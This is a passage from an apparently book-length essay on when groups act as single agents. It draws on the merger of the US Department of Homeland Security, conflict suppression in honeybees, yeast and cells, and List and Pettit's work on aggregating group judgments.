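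Departments can still narrow what an organisation notices, even if their heads are broad-minded. *Executives Perceptual Filters* (Starbuck and Milliken, 1988) describes the crew that inspected the space shuttle Challenger and its launch pad for ice on the morning of its last flight in 1986. The crew noticed that the solid rocket boosters were very cold, but didn't report it because their assignment was to look for ice. The cold had stiffened the seals in one booster, and the shuttle broke apart soon after launch.

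In another of their examples, managers at Facit, a maker of mechanical calculators, had their salesmen interview customers to find out how serious a threat electronic calculators were. Almost all the customers preferred mechanical ones. The salesmen kept reporting this while the number of customers fell sharply, because people who switched to electronic calculators were no longer customers and so weren't interviewed. To predict what Facit would do next, someone needed to know that the salesmen had interviewed only current customers.

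### Twenty-two agencies in one department

When existing organisations merge, their departments already have aims, files and habits of obedience. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Congress passed the Homeland Security Act, which President George W. Bush signed in November 2002. The Act brought 22 agencies together in a new Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which opened in January 2003. Most of the agencies joined on 1 March, with about 170,000 staff. The Coast Guard came from the Department of Transportation and the Customs Service from the Treasury, while the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) had been independent.

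The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, put the merger on its High-Risk List in January 2003. The list covers government activities that are especially vulnerable to waste or mismanagement, or that need major reform. According to GAO's page *DHS Management*, the merger was listed because the department had to turn 22 agencies, several with major management problems, into one. GAO has narrowed the entry over time.

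| High-Risk List | GAO's entry for the department |
|---|---|
| 2003 | Implementing and transforming the whole department |
| 2013 | Strengthening its management functions |
| 2023 | Strengthening its information technology and financial management |
| 2025 | The 2023 entry again, and a new one on federal disaster assistance |

This record measures how well a department is managed, not whether it is one agent. The Department of Defense has had entries on the list since the 1990s, and few people would doubt that it can act as a whole. But many of the problems GAO found at DHS concern things that would make its 22 agencies one agent, such as common records and the ability to direct spending, so GAO's reports are useful evidence about memory and control.

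### What the law changed at once

The department's legal boundary appeared almost at once. A customs inspector who worked for the Treasury on 28 February 2003 worked for DHS on 1 March, probably at the same desk. The law also abolished the Immigration and Naturalization Service and split its work among three parts of the new department. The FBI and the CIA remained outside, although the department would depend on them for information about terrorists.

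The Department of Homeland Security does not fully control its agencies. The president can transfer the Coast Guard to the Navy, and Congress can order the transfer in wartime. Congressional committees also continued to question and instruct individual agencies. The commission that investigated the 2001 attacks reported in 2004 that the department's leaders appeared before 88 committees and subcommittees, and recommended a single main point of oversight in each chamber. The House created a permanent homeland security committee in 2005, but other committees kept much of their authority over the Coast Guard and immigration. In 2013, a task force co-sponsored by the Aspen Institute counted more than 100 committees and subcommittees with some jurisdiction over the department.

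An agency head who disagrees with the secretary can therefore often find a sympathetic committee. Inside the department, the secretary is the definite person Simon's weaker rule requires. But the committees can change an agency's budget or legal duties, and the secretary can't overrule them.

### Why its records took longer

Each agency brought its own records when it joined the department, and combining them has taken more than two decades. The department began a project to consolidate its personnel systems in 2003. A GAO summary that OrangeSlices AI republished describes duplicate systems and paper-based processes dating from the merger, and its title refers to "longstanding gaps".

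Financial records have been at least as difficult. The department abandoned one attempt at a common financial system in 2005, after spending about $52 million, and cancelled another in 2011. It then began modernising the systems of a few agencies at a time. GAO's *Financial Management Systems* (2024) found that the department had a multiyear plan but no comprehensive strategy for its financial problems. According to FedScoop, the department had moved the Coast Guard to a new system but was still preparing to move FEMA and Immigration and Customs Enforcement.

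Shared databases have also run late. GAO reports significant delays in the Homeland Advanced Recognition Technology program, a replacement for the department's store of fingerprints and other biometric data. GAO's *Chief Information Officer Open Recommendations* (2025) lists 43 open recommendations for the department's chief information officer, 15 of which also concern the information officers of its separate agencies.

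The department has nevertheless acquired some memory of its own. In 2003, anyone who wanted to know about its finances would have had to ask 22 agencies. For the 2013 budget year, auditors gave it a clean opinion on all its financial statements for the first time, which meant it could reliably report what the whole department owned and owed. The auditors still found serious weaknesses in the controls behind those figures, and much of the detail remained in the agencies' own systems.

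### How far the secretary can direct the whole

The budget gives the secretary partial control. Since the 2004 budget year, Congress has normally funded the department through a single homeland security bill. The department's discretionary budget is now about $60 billion a year, with additional money for disasters, according to GAO's *Department of Homeland Security* (2025). But the bill assigns the money to particular agencies and purposes. The secretary can generally move no more than 5 per cent of one appropriation to another, and must notify the appropriations committees when doing so.

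For years, the agencies did not even use the same spending categories. Most adopted a common set for the 2017 budget year, and the Coast Guard followed two years later. Before then, anyone comparing what two agencies spent on operations first had to work out what each counted as operations.

Personnel rules were harder to unify. The Homeland Security Act let the department write its own rules on pay, discipline and union bargaining, which it issued in 2005. Unions sued, and federal courts blocked the bargaining rules in 2005 and 2006. The department gave up most of the system within a few years. Airport screeners have separate employment rules, and most of the Coast Guard's staff are military, so the secretary has more authority over some members than others. A Coast Guard sailor can be punished for refusing a transfer that a civilian employee could resist through a union.

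Hurricane Katrina showed how little authority the secretary had over at least one agency head. When the storm struck New Orleans in August 2005, FEMA's director, Michael Brown, dealt directly with the White House. He later told a Senate committee that calling the secretary, Michael Chertoff, would have wasted his time. More than two years after FEMA had legally ceased to be an independent agency, it was still acting much like one. Congress responded in 2006 by strengthening FEMA and protecting it from reorganisation by the secretary, so the law now limits how fully the department's agencies can merge.

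A more recent secretary, Kristi Noem, used the authority of the office more forcefully. In June 2025, she ordered that every contract and grant above $100,000 come to her for approval. Her ability to impose one rule on all the agencies shows that control from the top had become real. It is less clear whether the rule helped the department direct its work. After floods in Texas that July, news organisations reported that waiting for her approval had delayed FEMA's response, which the department denied. Simon had warned in 1946 that in a large organisation, it is slow and cumbersome to send each matter up through several levels for a decision and back down as an order.

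By these measures, DHS gained a legal boundary in a day, had one reliable set of accounts after about ten years, and still has only partial control over its agencies. A statute can change whom people work for overnight. To keep common records, people must agree on categories, replace equipment and correct old entries. Control also requires members to accept the new head's decisions as premises for their own, which they may learn to do only after several conflicts have shown whose decisions stand. Other mergers may go faster, since a firm that buys a competitor doesn't have to persuade 100 committees, but its new staff will also bring their own files and habits.

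A department can also lose these gains. HSToday's *DHS Acquisition Costs Rise by $11.4B as Programs Adapt to Changing Conditions* reports that GAO found the department had dissolved a key office for overseeing major purchases in October 2025, and that some purchasing programs had lost up to 20 per cent of their staff. Two years earlier, GAO had dropped purchasing, among other functions, from the department's high-risk entry.

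## How conflict among members is suppressed: evidence from biology

FEMA's director could ignore the secretary because FEMA had its own allies and powers, and it could have kept working if Congress had dissolved the department. A liver cell's distant ancestors also lived and reproduced on their own, but a liver cell can't survive for long outside the body and has almost nothing to gain by working against the other cells.

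In *The Major Transitions in Evolution* (1995), the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry argued that mergers of this kind produced much of the complexity of life. Genes joined into genomes, single cells into animals and plants, and insects into colonies. *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality* (West, Fisher and colleagues, 2015) gives two conditions for a complete transition. First, units that could once reproduce independently can do so only as part of the whole. Second, the whole has so little internal conflict that biologists can treat it as a single individual that maximises its own *fitness*, meaning its success at passing on its genes.

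Biologists use the "interests" of a cell or a bee to mean whatever would leave more copies of its genes in later generations, which doesn't require the cell to have wishes or plans.

### Relatives and unlike partners

David Queller divided these mergers into two kinds in 1997. In one, the *fraternal* transition, relatives stay together. All the cells of a body descend from one fertilised egg, so they carry the same genes apart from new mutations. A liver cell's line ends when the body dies, but by keeping the body alive, the cell helps the egg or sperm cells pass on the genes it shares with them.

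In an *egalitarian* transition, partners of different kinds join together. Mitochondria, the structures that release energy from food inside our cells, descend from bacteria that began living inside another cell. They are not related to the host, but they reach the next generation only inside its offspring, so any that harmed the host would usually reduce their own chances of being passed on. This limits conflict best when all the mitochondria in a host are closely related. If a host carried several strains, one that multiplied quickly at the host's expense could crowd out the others.

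Some conflict remains even here. Plants usually pass on their mitochondria through seeds but not pollen, and some plants carry mitochondrial genes that stop them from making pollen.

Partners that move between hosts gain less from cooperating. Young squid collect glowing bacteria from the sea and expel any that don't glow. Legumes collect nitrogen-fixing bacteria from the soil and give more resources to those that supply more nitrogen. West and colleagues doubt that such sanctions can suppress enough conflict to complete a transition.

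### Hamilton's rule

In 1964, the biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out when natural selection favours helping a relative at a cost to oneself. If the helper loses *C* offspring and the relative gains *B*, helping spreads when

*rB* − *C* > 0,

where *r* is their relatedness, roughly the share of genes they have in common through recent descent. It is 1 for clones, ½ for full siblings and ¼ for half-siblings. A bird that gives up one chick so that its full brother can raise three more comes out ahead, since ½ × 3 − 1 = ½. For a half-brother the result is ¼ × 3 − 1 = −¼, so selection works against helping.

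For a group to become one individual, selection must also favour members that do what is best for the group. Suppose a young insect can help its mother raise five more siblings or leave and raise four offspring of its own. The family produces more young if it stays. If its parents mated only with each other, it is related by ½ to siblings and offspring alike, so staying is worth 5 × ½ = 2.5 and leaving is worth 4 × ½ = 2. If its mother mated equally with two males, its average relatedness to her young falls to ⅜. Staying is then worth only 5 × ⅜ = 1.875, so selection favours leaving.

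A sixth sibling would make staying the better choice again, but the disagreement would return whenever the advantage of helping was small. West and colleagues therefore argue that greater benefits from cooperation can't make up for lower relatedness in a major transition.

The history of life fits this argument well. According to one survey, organisms became permanently multicellular only in lineages where daughter cells stay together after division. Cellular slime moulds instead form groups when separate amoebae gather under harsh conditions, and they still spend many generations as single cells. Colonies whose queens can't breed without workers arose only from ancestors that mated for life or reproduced asexually. *Multicellularity in animals* compares lifelong monogamy in insects to the single cell from which a body grows, because both make a member as closely related to the young it helps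 as to any it might produce itself.

Relatedness alone doesn't explain why eusocial colonies evolve. *Inclusive Fitness Theorizing Invokes Phenomena That Are Not Relevant for the Evolution of Eusociality* points out that thousands of insect species have the same relatedness between mothers and offspring, but only a few evolved these colonies. Monogamy may be necessary but not sufficient. West and colleagues argue that an ecological benefit is also needed, such as a nest worth defending.

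### How honeybees police one another

A honeybee queen mates with 10 to 20 males, so most of her workers are half-sisters. Multiple mating evolved after workers were already committed to the colony, but a conflict remains over who produces the males. Workers can't mate, but they have ovaries, and their unfertilised eggs develop into males.

Since a male has no father, a worker shares half her genes with her own son and a quarter with her brother, the queen's son. Her relatedness to another worker's son depends on how many males the queen mated with. A worker's relatedness is ¾ to a full sister and ¼ to a half-sister, and half as much to that sister's son.

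| Males the queen mated with | Own son | Queen's son | Another worker's son, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.15 |

In a honeybee colony, each worker would gain most by laying eggs herself while stopping other workers from doing so. Francis Ratnieks predicted that workers would police one another. Ratnieks and Visscher tested this in *Worker policing in the honeybee* (1989) by giving colonies eggs laid by queens and by workers. They moved the eggs with forceps into the cells where males develop and checked them at intervals (Ratnieks, *Male Production*, lecture slides). Within an hour, many of the workers' eggs were gone, while queens' eggs remained. All 15 colonies discriminated against the workers' eggs.

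In experiments where eggs were moved with forceps, workers killed about 98 per cent of worker-laid eggs but also about half of the queen-laid ones, which would make policing very wasteful. The handling may have caused some of the queen-laid losses. When Kärcher and Ratnieks (2014), in *Killing and replacing queen-laid eggs*, left the queen's eggs where she had laid them, workers removed only 9.6 per cent of those in male cells over two days, and the queen soon replaced most of the removed eggs.

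Honey bee workers lay eggs despite policing, and the colony looks harmonious to a beekeeper because other bees remove most of those eggs. Visscher (1996), in *Reproductive conflict in honey bees*, used genetic markers to find out whether queens or workers had laid 1,950 eggs in four ordinary colonies. Workers had laid an estimated 2.75 per cent of the male eggs he collected after two hours, but only 0.29 per cent of those he collected after sixteen. In a separate test, the bees removed worker-laid eggs so fast that only about a fifth would remain after an hour. From these results, Visscher estimated that workers lay about 7 per cent of male eggs, though anything from 4 to 14 per cent would fit his data. Only about 0.1 per cent of adult males are workers' sons.

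Policing also seems to deter workers from laying eggs. Ratnieks reports a comparison of the honeybee with nine wasp species in which fewer workers laid eggs where policing was more effective. Unlike authority in an organisation, this policing needs no one in charge. A queen can police a small nest herself, but in a colony of up to 50,000 workers, only the workers are numerous enough to do so.

If relatedness explains policing, workers should police one another more often in species where they are more closely related to the queen's sons than to other workers' sons. Tom Wenseleers and Ratnieks tested this in 2006 with data on 109 species of ants, bees and wasps. Workers policed one another in all seven species with that pattern of relatedness, but in only 7 of the 34 other species for which there was behavioural evidence.

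Those last seven species need another explanation. *Conflict over Male Parentage in Social Insects* (2004) argues that researchers had neglected efficiency, and that policing might benefit a colony simply because workers that lay eggs do less for it. An ant study, *Mechanisms of social regulation change across colony development in an ant*, complicates both explanations. Workers removed one another's eggs only once a colony had grown large, although relatedness had stayed the same. Small colonies did no policing, even though they lose the most when a worker stops working. However, workers in small colonies seem not to reproduce, so there may be nothing to police. Relatedness helps predict which species police, but not when a particular colony will start.

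### Yeast that evolved into clusters

The biologist William Ratcliff and his colleagues have watched single-celled yeast take some of the same early steps towards multicellularity as the first animals. For *Experimental evolution of multicellularity* (Ratcliff, Denison and colleagues, 2012), they grew ten populations of baker's yeast in tubes of liquid. Each day they let the tubes stand for 45 minutes, then moved only the bottom one per cent of the liquid to fresh food. They later replaced the wait with a brief spin in a centrifuge. Clumps sink faster than single cells, so clumping helped yeast reach the next tube.

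After 60 transfers, snowflake-shaped clusters dominated all ten populations. A cluster forms because new cells fail to separate from their mother cells. Under selection for sinking, clusters had a 34 per cent fitness advantage over single cells. Without that selection, they seemed to do about 10 per cent worse, although chance could explain that difference.

Snowflake yeast clusters avoid genetic conflict without any policing. *Origins of multicellular evolvability in snowflake yeast* traces the snowflake shape to a single mutation and explains how that shape limits conflict. Every cell stays attached to its mother, so a cluster is a branching family tree. When a branch breaks off, it starts a new cluster whose cells all descend from the one at the branch's base. If a mutant that grew at its neighbours' expense appeared in one branch, its descendants would soon end up in a cluster of their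 own, with only one another to exploit.

To test whether selection acted on whole clusters, Ratcliff and colleagues gave some populations 5 minutes to sink and others 15 or 25. After 35 more transfers, clusters in the 5-minute group grew to more than twice their ancestor's size before they reproduced. In the first experiment, clusters also contained more dying cells after 60 transfers than after 14. The dead cells often lay where a branch broke off, and clusters with more of them produced smaller offspring relative to their own size. Ratcliff and colleagues interpret this as division of labour, in which some cells die so that the cluster can reproduce. When they used a chemical to make more cells die, offspring became smaller, which supports part of that interpretation. But crowding inside a cluster can also break its branches, so clusters can reproduce without cells dying.

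The group began a longer experiment in 2018, this time deleting the relevant gene so that every population started out as clusters. Bozdag, Zamani-Dahaj and colleagues report on its first 600 rounds, or about 3,000 generations, in *De novo evolution of macroscopic multicellularity* (2023). In the five populations that couldn't use oxygen, the average cluster grew from about 100 cells to about 450,000, large enough to see without a microscope. Longer cells and tangled branches held the clusters together, even after individual links between cells broke. Clusters in the populations that used oxygen grew only about sixfold, apparently because too little oxygen reached their inner cells.

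To test whether the large clusters formed when unrelated yeast stuck together, the researchers labelled some yeast red and some green and grew them together for five rounds. All 70 clusters they examined had a single colour, which suggests that each cluster grew from related cells.

Selection for large clusters also changed the cells themselves. In *Genome duplication in a long-term multicellularity evolution experiment*, Tong, Datta and colleagues (2025) found that yeast in all ten populations they studied had doubled their chromosomes within the first 50 days and still had the extra copies at 1,000 days. Doubling makes cells larger and longer, which makes clusters larger. When the researchers selected for small clusters instead, 22 of 40 populations lost some of the extra chromosomes.

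Groups seem easy to evolve. In *Evolutionary Transitions to Multicellularity*, Ratcliff (2026) counts at least 45 origins of multicellularity among organisms with complex cells, and reports that groups took 100 to 750 generations to form in laboratory experiments. Becoming one individual takes more than forming a group. In the 2012 experiment, single cells that the researchers separated from clusters could still grow into new ones, so the yeast had evolved much further towards low conflict than towards mutual dependence. Outsiders can also exploit clusters. *Population density constrains coexistence of cooperative and cheating Kluyveromyces lactis* describes single-celled yeast of another species that sink quickly by attaching to clusters, and that grow faster than the clusters do.

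### Levin's account of cells and cancer

Shared genes explain why cells have little reason to compete, but not how they act together to build a leg. Michael Levin's *The Computational Boundary of a “Self”* (2019) addresses this second problem. It defines an individual by the goals it can pursue and the scale of those goals. A single cell keeps its own chemistry within limits. When a salamander loses a leg, the cells in the stump together rebuild it and stop when it is complete, which no single cell could do.

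Levin thinks that *gap junctions*, channels that join the insides of neighbouring cells, help cells to make this step. In Markov blanket terms, they open a way through the boundary between members. *Biology, Buddhism, and AI*, which Levin co-wrote, gives the example of an injury that causes a burst of calcium in one cell. The calcium spreads to the neighbours, and nothing marks which cell it came from, so each neighbour responds as if the injury were its own. On this view, the cells are as selfish as before, but the "self" they serve has become larger.

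*Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* (2022), also by Levin, presents the hypothesis that cancer is the reverse process. In this account, a cell that closes its gap junctions loses access to the tissue's signals, and its self shrinks back to a single cell. It then treats the rest of the body as surroundings to feed on and spread through, as its single-celled ancestors treated their environment.

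Some experiments fit this idea. In 1966, Werner Loewenstein and Yoshinobu Kanno found that electrical signals passed between normal liver cells but not between liver cancer cells. According to *Gap Junction–Mediated Communication in Melanoma*, this led to the hypothesis that loss of such communication is a general feature of cancer. In 2013, Brook Chernet and Levin gave tadpoles cancer-causing genes and then changed the voltage across their cells' membranes. Fewer tadpoles developed tumour-like growths, even though those genes were still present.

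The first result is a correlation, so cells might lose their connections because they have become cancerous. The second shows that electrical conditions affect whether tumours form. Neither shows that cancer cells have smaller goals. Other evidence fits the proposal badly. In 2016, Qing Chen and colleagues reported that breast and lung cancer cells that had spread to the brain formed gap junctions with brain cells called astrocytes, which helped the tumours grow and resist chemotherapy. If sharing signals were enough to enlarge a cell's self, these connections should have restrained the tumours.

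Evolutionary biologists can explain cancer without mentioning goals. Mutations arise as a body's cells divide, and a line of cells that divides faster than its neighbours becomes more common, even though it usually dies with the body. In Tasmanian devils, a facial cancer passes between animals through bites, so the line has outlived the animal in which it began.

The two accounts are compatible, since one concerns why selection favours cooperation among cells and the other how cells coordinate. The dispute is over whether talk of goals adds anything to the biology of signals. By Dennett's test, it does if it leads to predictions that a description of the channels and voltages would miss, and the tadpole experiment doesn't yet settle whether it does. Gap junctions can't be the only route to a larger agent, because the honeybees in a colony have none between them. Levin's *Bioelectric networks*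 (2023) accepts that cognition elsewhere might exist without such networks.

### Two scales for comparing groups

Queller and Joan Strassmann suggest judging groups by how much their parts actually cooperate and how much they actually conflict. In *What is an organism?*, a set of slides by Queller and Strassmann, these two scales produce four types of group:

| | Less conflict | More conflict |
|---|---|---|
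| **More cooperation** | Organisms: a mouse, a honeybee colony, a host cell with its mitochondria | Societies: a human society, a legume with its root bacteria |
| **Less cooperation** | Simple groups: a clone of ordinary aphids, cattle egrets with buffalo | Competitors: lions and gazelles |

A group needs high cooperation and low conflict to count as an organism. Ordinary aphids from one clone have little to fight over, but they also do little for each other. A lineage can start with either high cooperation or low conflict and evolve the other. Honeybees already cooperated and then reduced conflict, while some aphids already had little conflict and became more cooperative when they evolved soldiers. The members of an organism don't have to touch, belong to the same species or have the same genes.

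*Contextual organismality* objects that plotting a group as one point on the graph makes it look unchanging, when ecological conditions can strengthen or dissolve it. The scales also have no units, and a group's position may depend on what it is doing. West and colleagues give the example of the ant *Formica exsecta*. Its colonies act as one when they forage and clear refuse, but the queen and workers conflict over how many males and females to raise. The landlords who shared pricing software would be similar, since if they acted as one at all, they did so in setting rents and not in making repairs.

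### Members who can leave

Maynard Smith and Szathmáry included the change from primate groups to human societies in their list of major transitions. *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions* (Carmel, Shavit and colleagues, 2023) describes a continuing debate over whether society is becoming a higher-level individual made up of people. West and colleagues think humans fail both of their conditions. People can have children without belonging to any particular firm or city, and conflict within human groups is obvious.

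A firm has no counterpart to clonal descent and only a partial counterpart to shared fate. Suppose the miller and the baker split their firm's profits equally, and the miller secretly sells flour that is worth 10 coins to the firm and keeps the 8 coins he gets for it. His share of the profits falls by 5 coins, so he comes out 3 coins ahead. A mitochondrion has no such opportunity outside its cell. The miller is more like the legume's bacteria, which can also live in the soil, and the firm has a similar remedy. It can pay him less or dismiss him if flour goes missing.

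Of these mechanisms, policing applies best to human groups, because it works among members with different interests. Workers at a bakery may each be tempted to take bread home, yet all object when somebody else does. But human rules can change within a week, and people can break them together or argue that they are unfair. People can also leave for a group that offers better terms, while a worker bee can't move to another hive when other bees keep removing her eggs.

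People who can leave a group are harder to bind to it. A skilled baker with another job offer, for example, risks little by disobeying. Being able to leave can also reduce conflict, because someone who dislikes the group's aims may go instead of fighting over them. And it protects members from a group that gains at their expense, as Kulveit's cult does. Belonging to several groups has similar effects. Cat keeps accounts for both the mill and the guild and doesn't depend on either for everything, so neither can count on her interests matching its own.

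Human groups can still be agents without becoming organisms. A firm can survive a miller who steals flour if there is enough agreement or enforcement for its decisions to take effect.

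## How a group reaches judgments that are not its members' judgments

When several people make a firm's decisions together, they often vote. If they vote on several connected questions, the results can contradict one another, even when each voter's own views are consistent.

### Three judges and a late delivery

Suppose a couple sue the firm because their wedding bread arrived at noon instead of nine. The firm is liable if and only if it had a valid contract with them and the delay was serious enough to break such a contract. Judge A thinks the entry in the order book was a contract, but that noon was early enough for a party at two. Judge B thinks the entry was too vague to be a contract, but that noon would have been too late if there had been one. Judge C agrees with the couple on both points.

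| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | No | No |
| Judge B | No | Yes | No |
| Judge C | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge applies the law correctly, but the majority answers are inconsistent. The firm wins by two to one if the judges vote only on liability, but the couple win if they vote on the contract and the breach and then apply the law to those results.

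The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager drew attention to this conflict between two ways of counting votes, which is known as the *doctrinal paradox*. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, focused more on the bottom row of the table. Any group that takes majority votes on connected questions may reach inconsistent answers, a problem they call the *discursive dilemma*. Mongin (2012) insists on distinguishing the two problems and notes that most of the later mathematics developed from the dilemma.

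The dilemma need not be rare. Suppose each judge is equally likely to answer yes or no to each of the first two questions, and every answer is independent of the others. Three judges can then answer in 64 equally likely ways, and 6 of these, about 9 per cent, produce the dilemma. For a very large panel, the figure approaches 25 per cent. Real judges don't answer at random, so these numbers give only a rough idea.

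A group can even reach a conclusion that every member rejects. Pettit (2003), in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, imagines a worker-owned company deciding whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. The workers agree to do so if the danger is serious, the guard would work and everyone could bear the loss. Each of three workers doubts a different one of these points, so all three oppose the sacrifice, but each point still passes by two votes to one. If the chairperson takes a vote on each point and derives the decision from the results, the company will give up the pay rise.

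### List and Pettit's impossibility theorem

List and Pettit proved that no method of *aggregation*, meaning a rule that turns the members' judgments into one set for the group, can meet four conditions that majority voting might seem to satisfy. A group that replaces majority voting with another rule must therefore still give up at least one of these conditions. The theorem applies to any group of two or more members that must make yes-or-no judgments, rather than report degrees of confidence, on two separate claims, on whether both are true, and on whether it is false that both are true.

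- *Universal domain*: the rule works for every combination of views, as long as each member's own views are rational.
- *Anonymity*: the result stays the same if members swap views, so nobody's vote has special weight.
- *Systematicity*: the group's answer to each question depends only on the members' answers to that question, and in the same way for every question.
- *Collective rationality*: the group answers every question, never accepts a claim together with its denial, and accepts whatever follows from what it has already accepted.

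The proof for three members starts from anonymity and systematicity, which together mean that the number of yes votes for a claim alone determines whether the group accepts it. In the wedding case, "there was a contract", "there was a breach" and "there were not both" each get two votes, so the court must accept all three or none. Accepting all three is a contradiction. If the court accepts none, it has to accept "there were both" in order to answer every question. But that implies there was a contract, which the court did not accept. For groups with an even number of members, List and Pettit use a case in which "both" and "not both" get equal numbers of votes, so the group must accept both claims or neither.

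Groups do reach consistent decisions, so they must give up at least one of the conditions. The table shows several ways to do this in the wedding case.

| What the court does | Condition it gives up | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Votes on contract and breach, then applies the law | Systematicity | Liable |
| Votes on liability, then contract, and infers the rest | Systematicity | Not liable: a contract but no breach |
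| Votes on liability, then breach, and infers the rest | Systematicity | Not liable: a breach but no contract |
| Lets Judge C decide everything | Anonymity | Liable |
| Accepts only what more than two-thirds support | Collective rationality | No answer to any question |
| Hears only cases in which the judges' views line up | Universal domain | The court doesn't hear the case |

Systematicity seems the easiest condition to give up. List and Pettit admit that it is more controversial than the others, and a court has a good reason to treat liability differently, since liability depends on the answers to the other questions. But any ranking of issues gives power to whoever chooses the order. The judges' views are the same in each of the first three rows, yet the court reaches three different sets of findings. People may also disagree about which questions should come first, because one person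 may treat as a premise what another treats as a conclusion.

A group that lets one member decide is consistent because that member is, but it loses what the others know. List and Pettit see a milder version of this in companies, where directors have the authority to resolve a contradiction and shareholders can revolt if they dislike the result.

Views line up if the members can sit in a row so that, on every question, everyone who says yes is on one side of everyone who says no. With an odd number of members, the person in the middle is then always in the majority, so the group's judgments match that person's and are consistent. The three judges can't sit in such a row, because each disagrees with both colleagues on one question and so must sit at an end, and a row has only two ends. Discussion may make members' views line up in this way, but a group can't count on it.

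Requiring more than two-thirds support keeps a group's answers to three connected questions consistent. Fewer than a third of the members reject each answer the group accepts, so even if it accepts three, at least one member accepts them all, and that member's views are consistent. But the group may leave so many questions open that it can't act, which is a particular problem for a court because it has to decide who wins.

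### What makes a decision the group's own

These rules determine what a group concludes, but they don't explain why the result is the group's decision rather than just something several people did. Suppose the manager announces that the firm will no longer sell on credit.

The philosopher Peter French, author of *Collective and Corporate Responsibility* (1984), argued that every corporation has a *corporate internal decision structure*. This consists of a chart of posts and levels of authority, and rules, covering procedures and basic policies, for recognising which decisions count as the corporation's. On his account, the manager's decision to end the innkeeper's credit is the firm's decision if she has the authority to make it, makes it in the proper way and acts on the firm's policy of avoiding bad debts. She may also privately want to annoy the innkeeper, but that isn't the firm's reason.

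An official chart can mislead, because the manager may sign whatever Dan puts in front of her. An analyst can allow for this by studying the rules people actually follow. A manager who follows every rule and still commits the firm to two conflicting policies is a harder problem for French's account.

Margaret Gilbert starts from what members owe one another. In her best-known example, two people go for a walk together. Each has shown the other that they are ready to commit to walking as a body, and both know this. Neither can cancel this *joint commitment* alone, so if one strides ahead, the other is entitled to complain. In Gilbert's view, a group believes something when its members are jointly committed to believing it as a body, even if none of them personally believes it. If the miller and the baker jointly commit the firm to giving no credit, the miller wrongs the baker by quietly selling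 a neighbour flour on credit.

French and Gilbert would disagree about some decisions. If all the staff agree over supper to stop giving credit, Gilbert can count this as the group's decision, but under French's account it isn't the firm's decision until someone follows the firm's procedure. Gilbert's account has more difficulty with a helper who started last week and never agreed to anything about credit. She could say that when he took the job, he joined a commitment to accept the manager's decisions, but that would bring her closer to French.

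Michael Bratman explains *shared intention* without a group agent. As Pettit summarises it, two people share an intention to paint the shop front if each intends that they paint it, each intends this because both do, and both are aware of all this. Bratman also requires their plans to fit together, so they don't share the intention if one insists on red and the other on blue. Every intention in this account belongs to one of the two painters. The account works well for a small joint project, but less well for a large firm, where someone may order paint without knowing what it is for.

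Pettit objects that mutual awareness, which Bratman and Gilbert both rely on, doesn't make a group consistent. Even if everyone knows and accepts that the group's view is whatever the majority thinks at the time, the group could still contradict itself from one meeting to the next.

### The argument for real group agents

List and Pettit argue that some groups are agents in their own right. Their argument has four steps:

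1. A group with a purpose must keep its judgments consistent over time.
2. To do this, it must sometimes depart from the majority on a single issue.
3. An observer therefore can't work out the group's judgments by looking at the members' judgments issue by issue.
4. Talk of the group's own judgments therefore helps to explain what it does.

Pettit uses the example of a political party to argue that a group needs to be consistent. In March the party votes not to raise taxes, in June it votes to spend more on defence, and in September it must decide whether to spend more on everything else. One member wants to pay for defence by cutting other spending. Another wants to pay for other spending by cutting defence. A third wants more of both and would raise taxes. Each has a workable budget, but if the party follows the majority every time, it will commit to spending more on everything without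 raising taxes.

Voters would then stop taking the party seriously. It could withdraw an earlier promise, but nobody could rely on a party that did so every time. This problem can arise even if the members don't agree on their reasons, as long as the party keeps a record of its decisions and some of them bear on later ones.

### Whether a group has to be consistent

Courts are the standard example of the dilemma, but they may not need to resolve it. Rich and Knowlton (2025), in *Courts as Multivocal Group Agents*, point out that many courts publish their judges' separate opinions and give effect both to the vote on the outcome and to the votes on points of law. In *R. v. Parranto*, for example, nine Canadian judges split four, two, two and one across four opinions. In *R. v. Tutton*, six judges split evenly on the outcome, yet lawyers still cite the case on criminal fault.

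A court can work this way because its verdict settles the dispute between the parties, while its findings on points of law guide later cases. Rich and Knowlton accept that a court whose findings don't support its verdict is still irrational in one sense, but they think courts are probably group agents.

So requiring a group to be consistent in everything it decides is too strong. The requirement is more convincing for judgments that guide the same action. If the firm has sixty loaves for Saturday and promises all of them to each of two weddings, it can't keep both promises, whatever its reasons for making them.

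### Whether the members stay in control

List and Pettit's theorem supports the claim that a group must sometimes overrule its majority, since the ways of avoiding this have serious drawbacks. But the theorem takes the members' stated judgments as given, and members who know the rule for combining them may not state their judgments honestly. In *Groups as fictional agents*, Moen (2023) argues that the case for real group agents fails once we look at how individuals interact within groups. He accepts that group agency can be a useful fiction, but holds that the real agents are the individuals.

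The workers' company shows how this could happen. One of the three workers believes the danger is serious and the guard would work, but can't bear the loss of pay. If she votes that the guard wouldn't work, that point fails two to one and everyone keeps the pay rise they wanted. The company's conclusion then matches its members' wishes without the procedure overruling anyone.

But the minutes now record that the guard wouldn't work, although two of the three workers believe it would. If a manufacturer offers the company a free guard next year, the minutes will count against accepting it. An observer who knows only what the members believe would miss this. So dishonest voting can make a group's judgment match its members' on one question but differ from theirs on another.

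How the workers treat the minutes determines which description predicts better. If they rewrite the record whenever it is inconvenient, their own wishes explain what the company does, and Moen is right about that company. If they treat the record as binding, the company's judgments still help explain what it does. In their 2011 book *Group Agency*, List and Pettit suggest encouraging honest votes by choosing suitable procedures or building a culture in which members approve of honesty. Neither is certain to work, so the extent to which a group has its own judgments depends partly on its members' motives.

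### Whether the procedure is all there is

Pettit accepts that only individuals vote, count the votes and carry out the result. He says that if we copied all the members, including their judgments and their readiness to follow the same procedure, we would also copy the group's judgments. He claims only that the members' views on an issue don't always determine the group's view on that issue.

He adds that a group can form an intention before its members do. When the chairperson announces that the company will give up the pay rise, no worker yet intends this. The workers form that intention afterwards, because of the company's decision.

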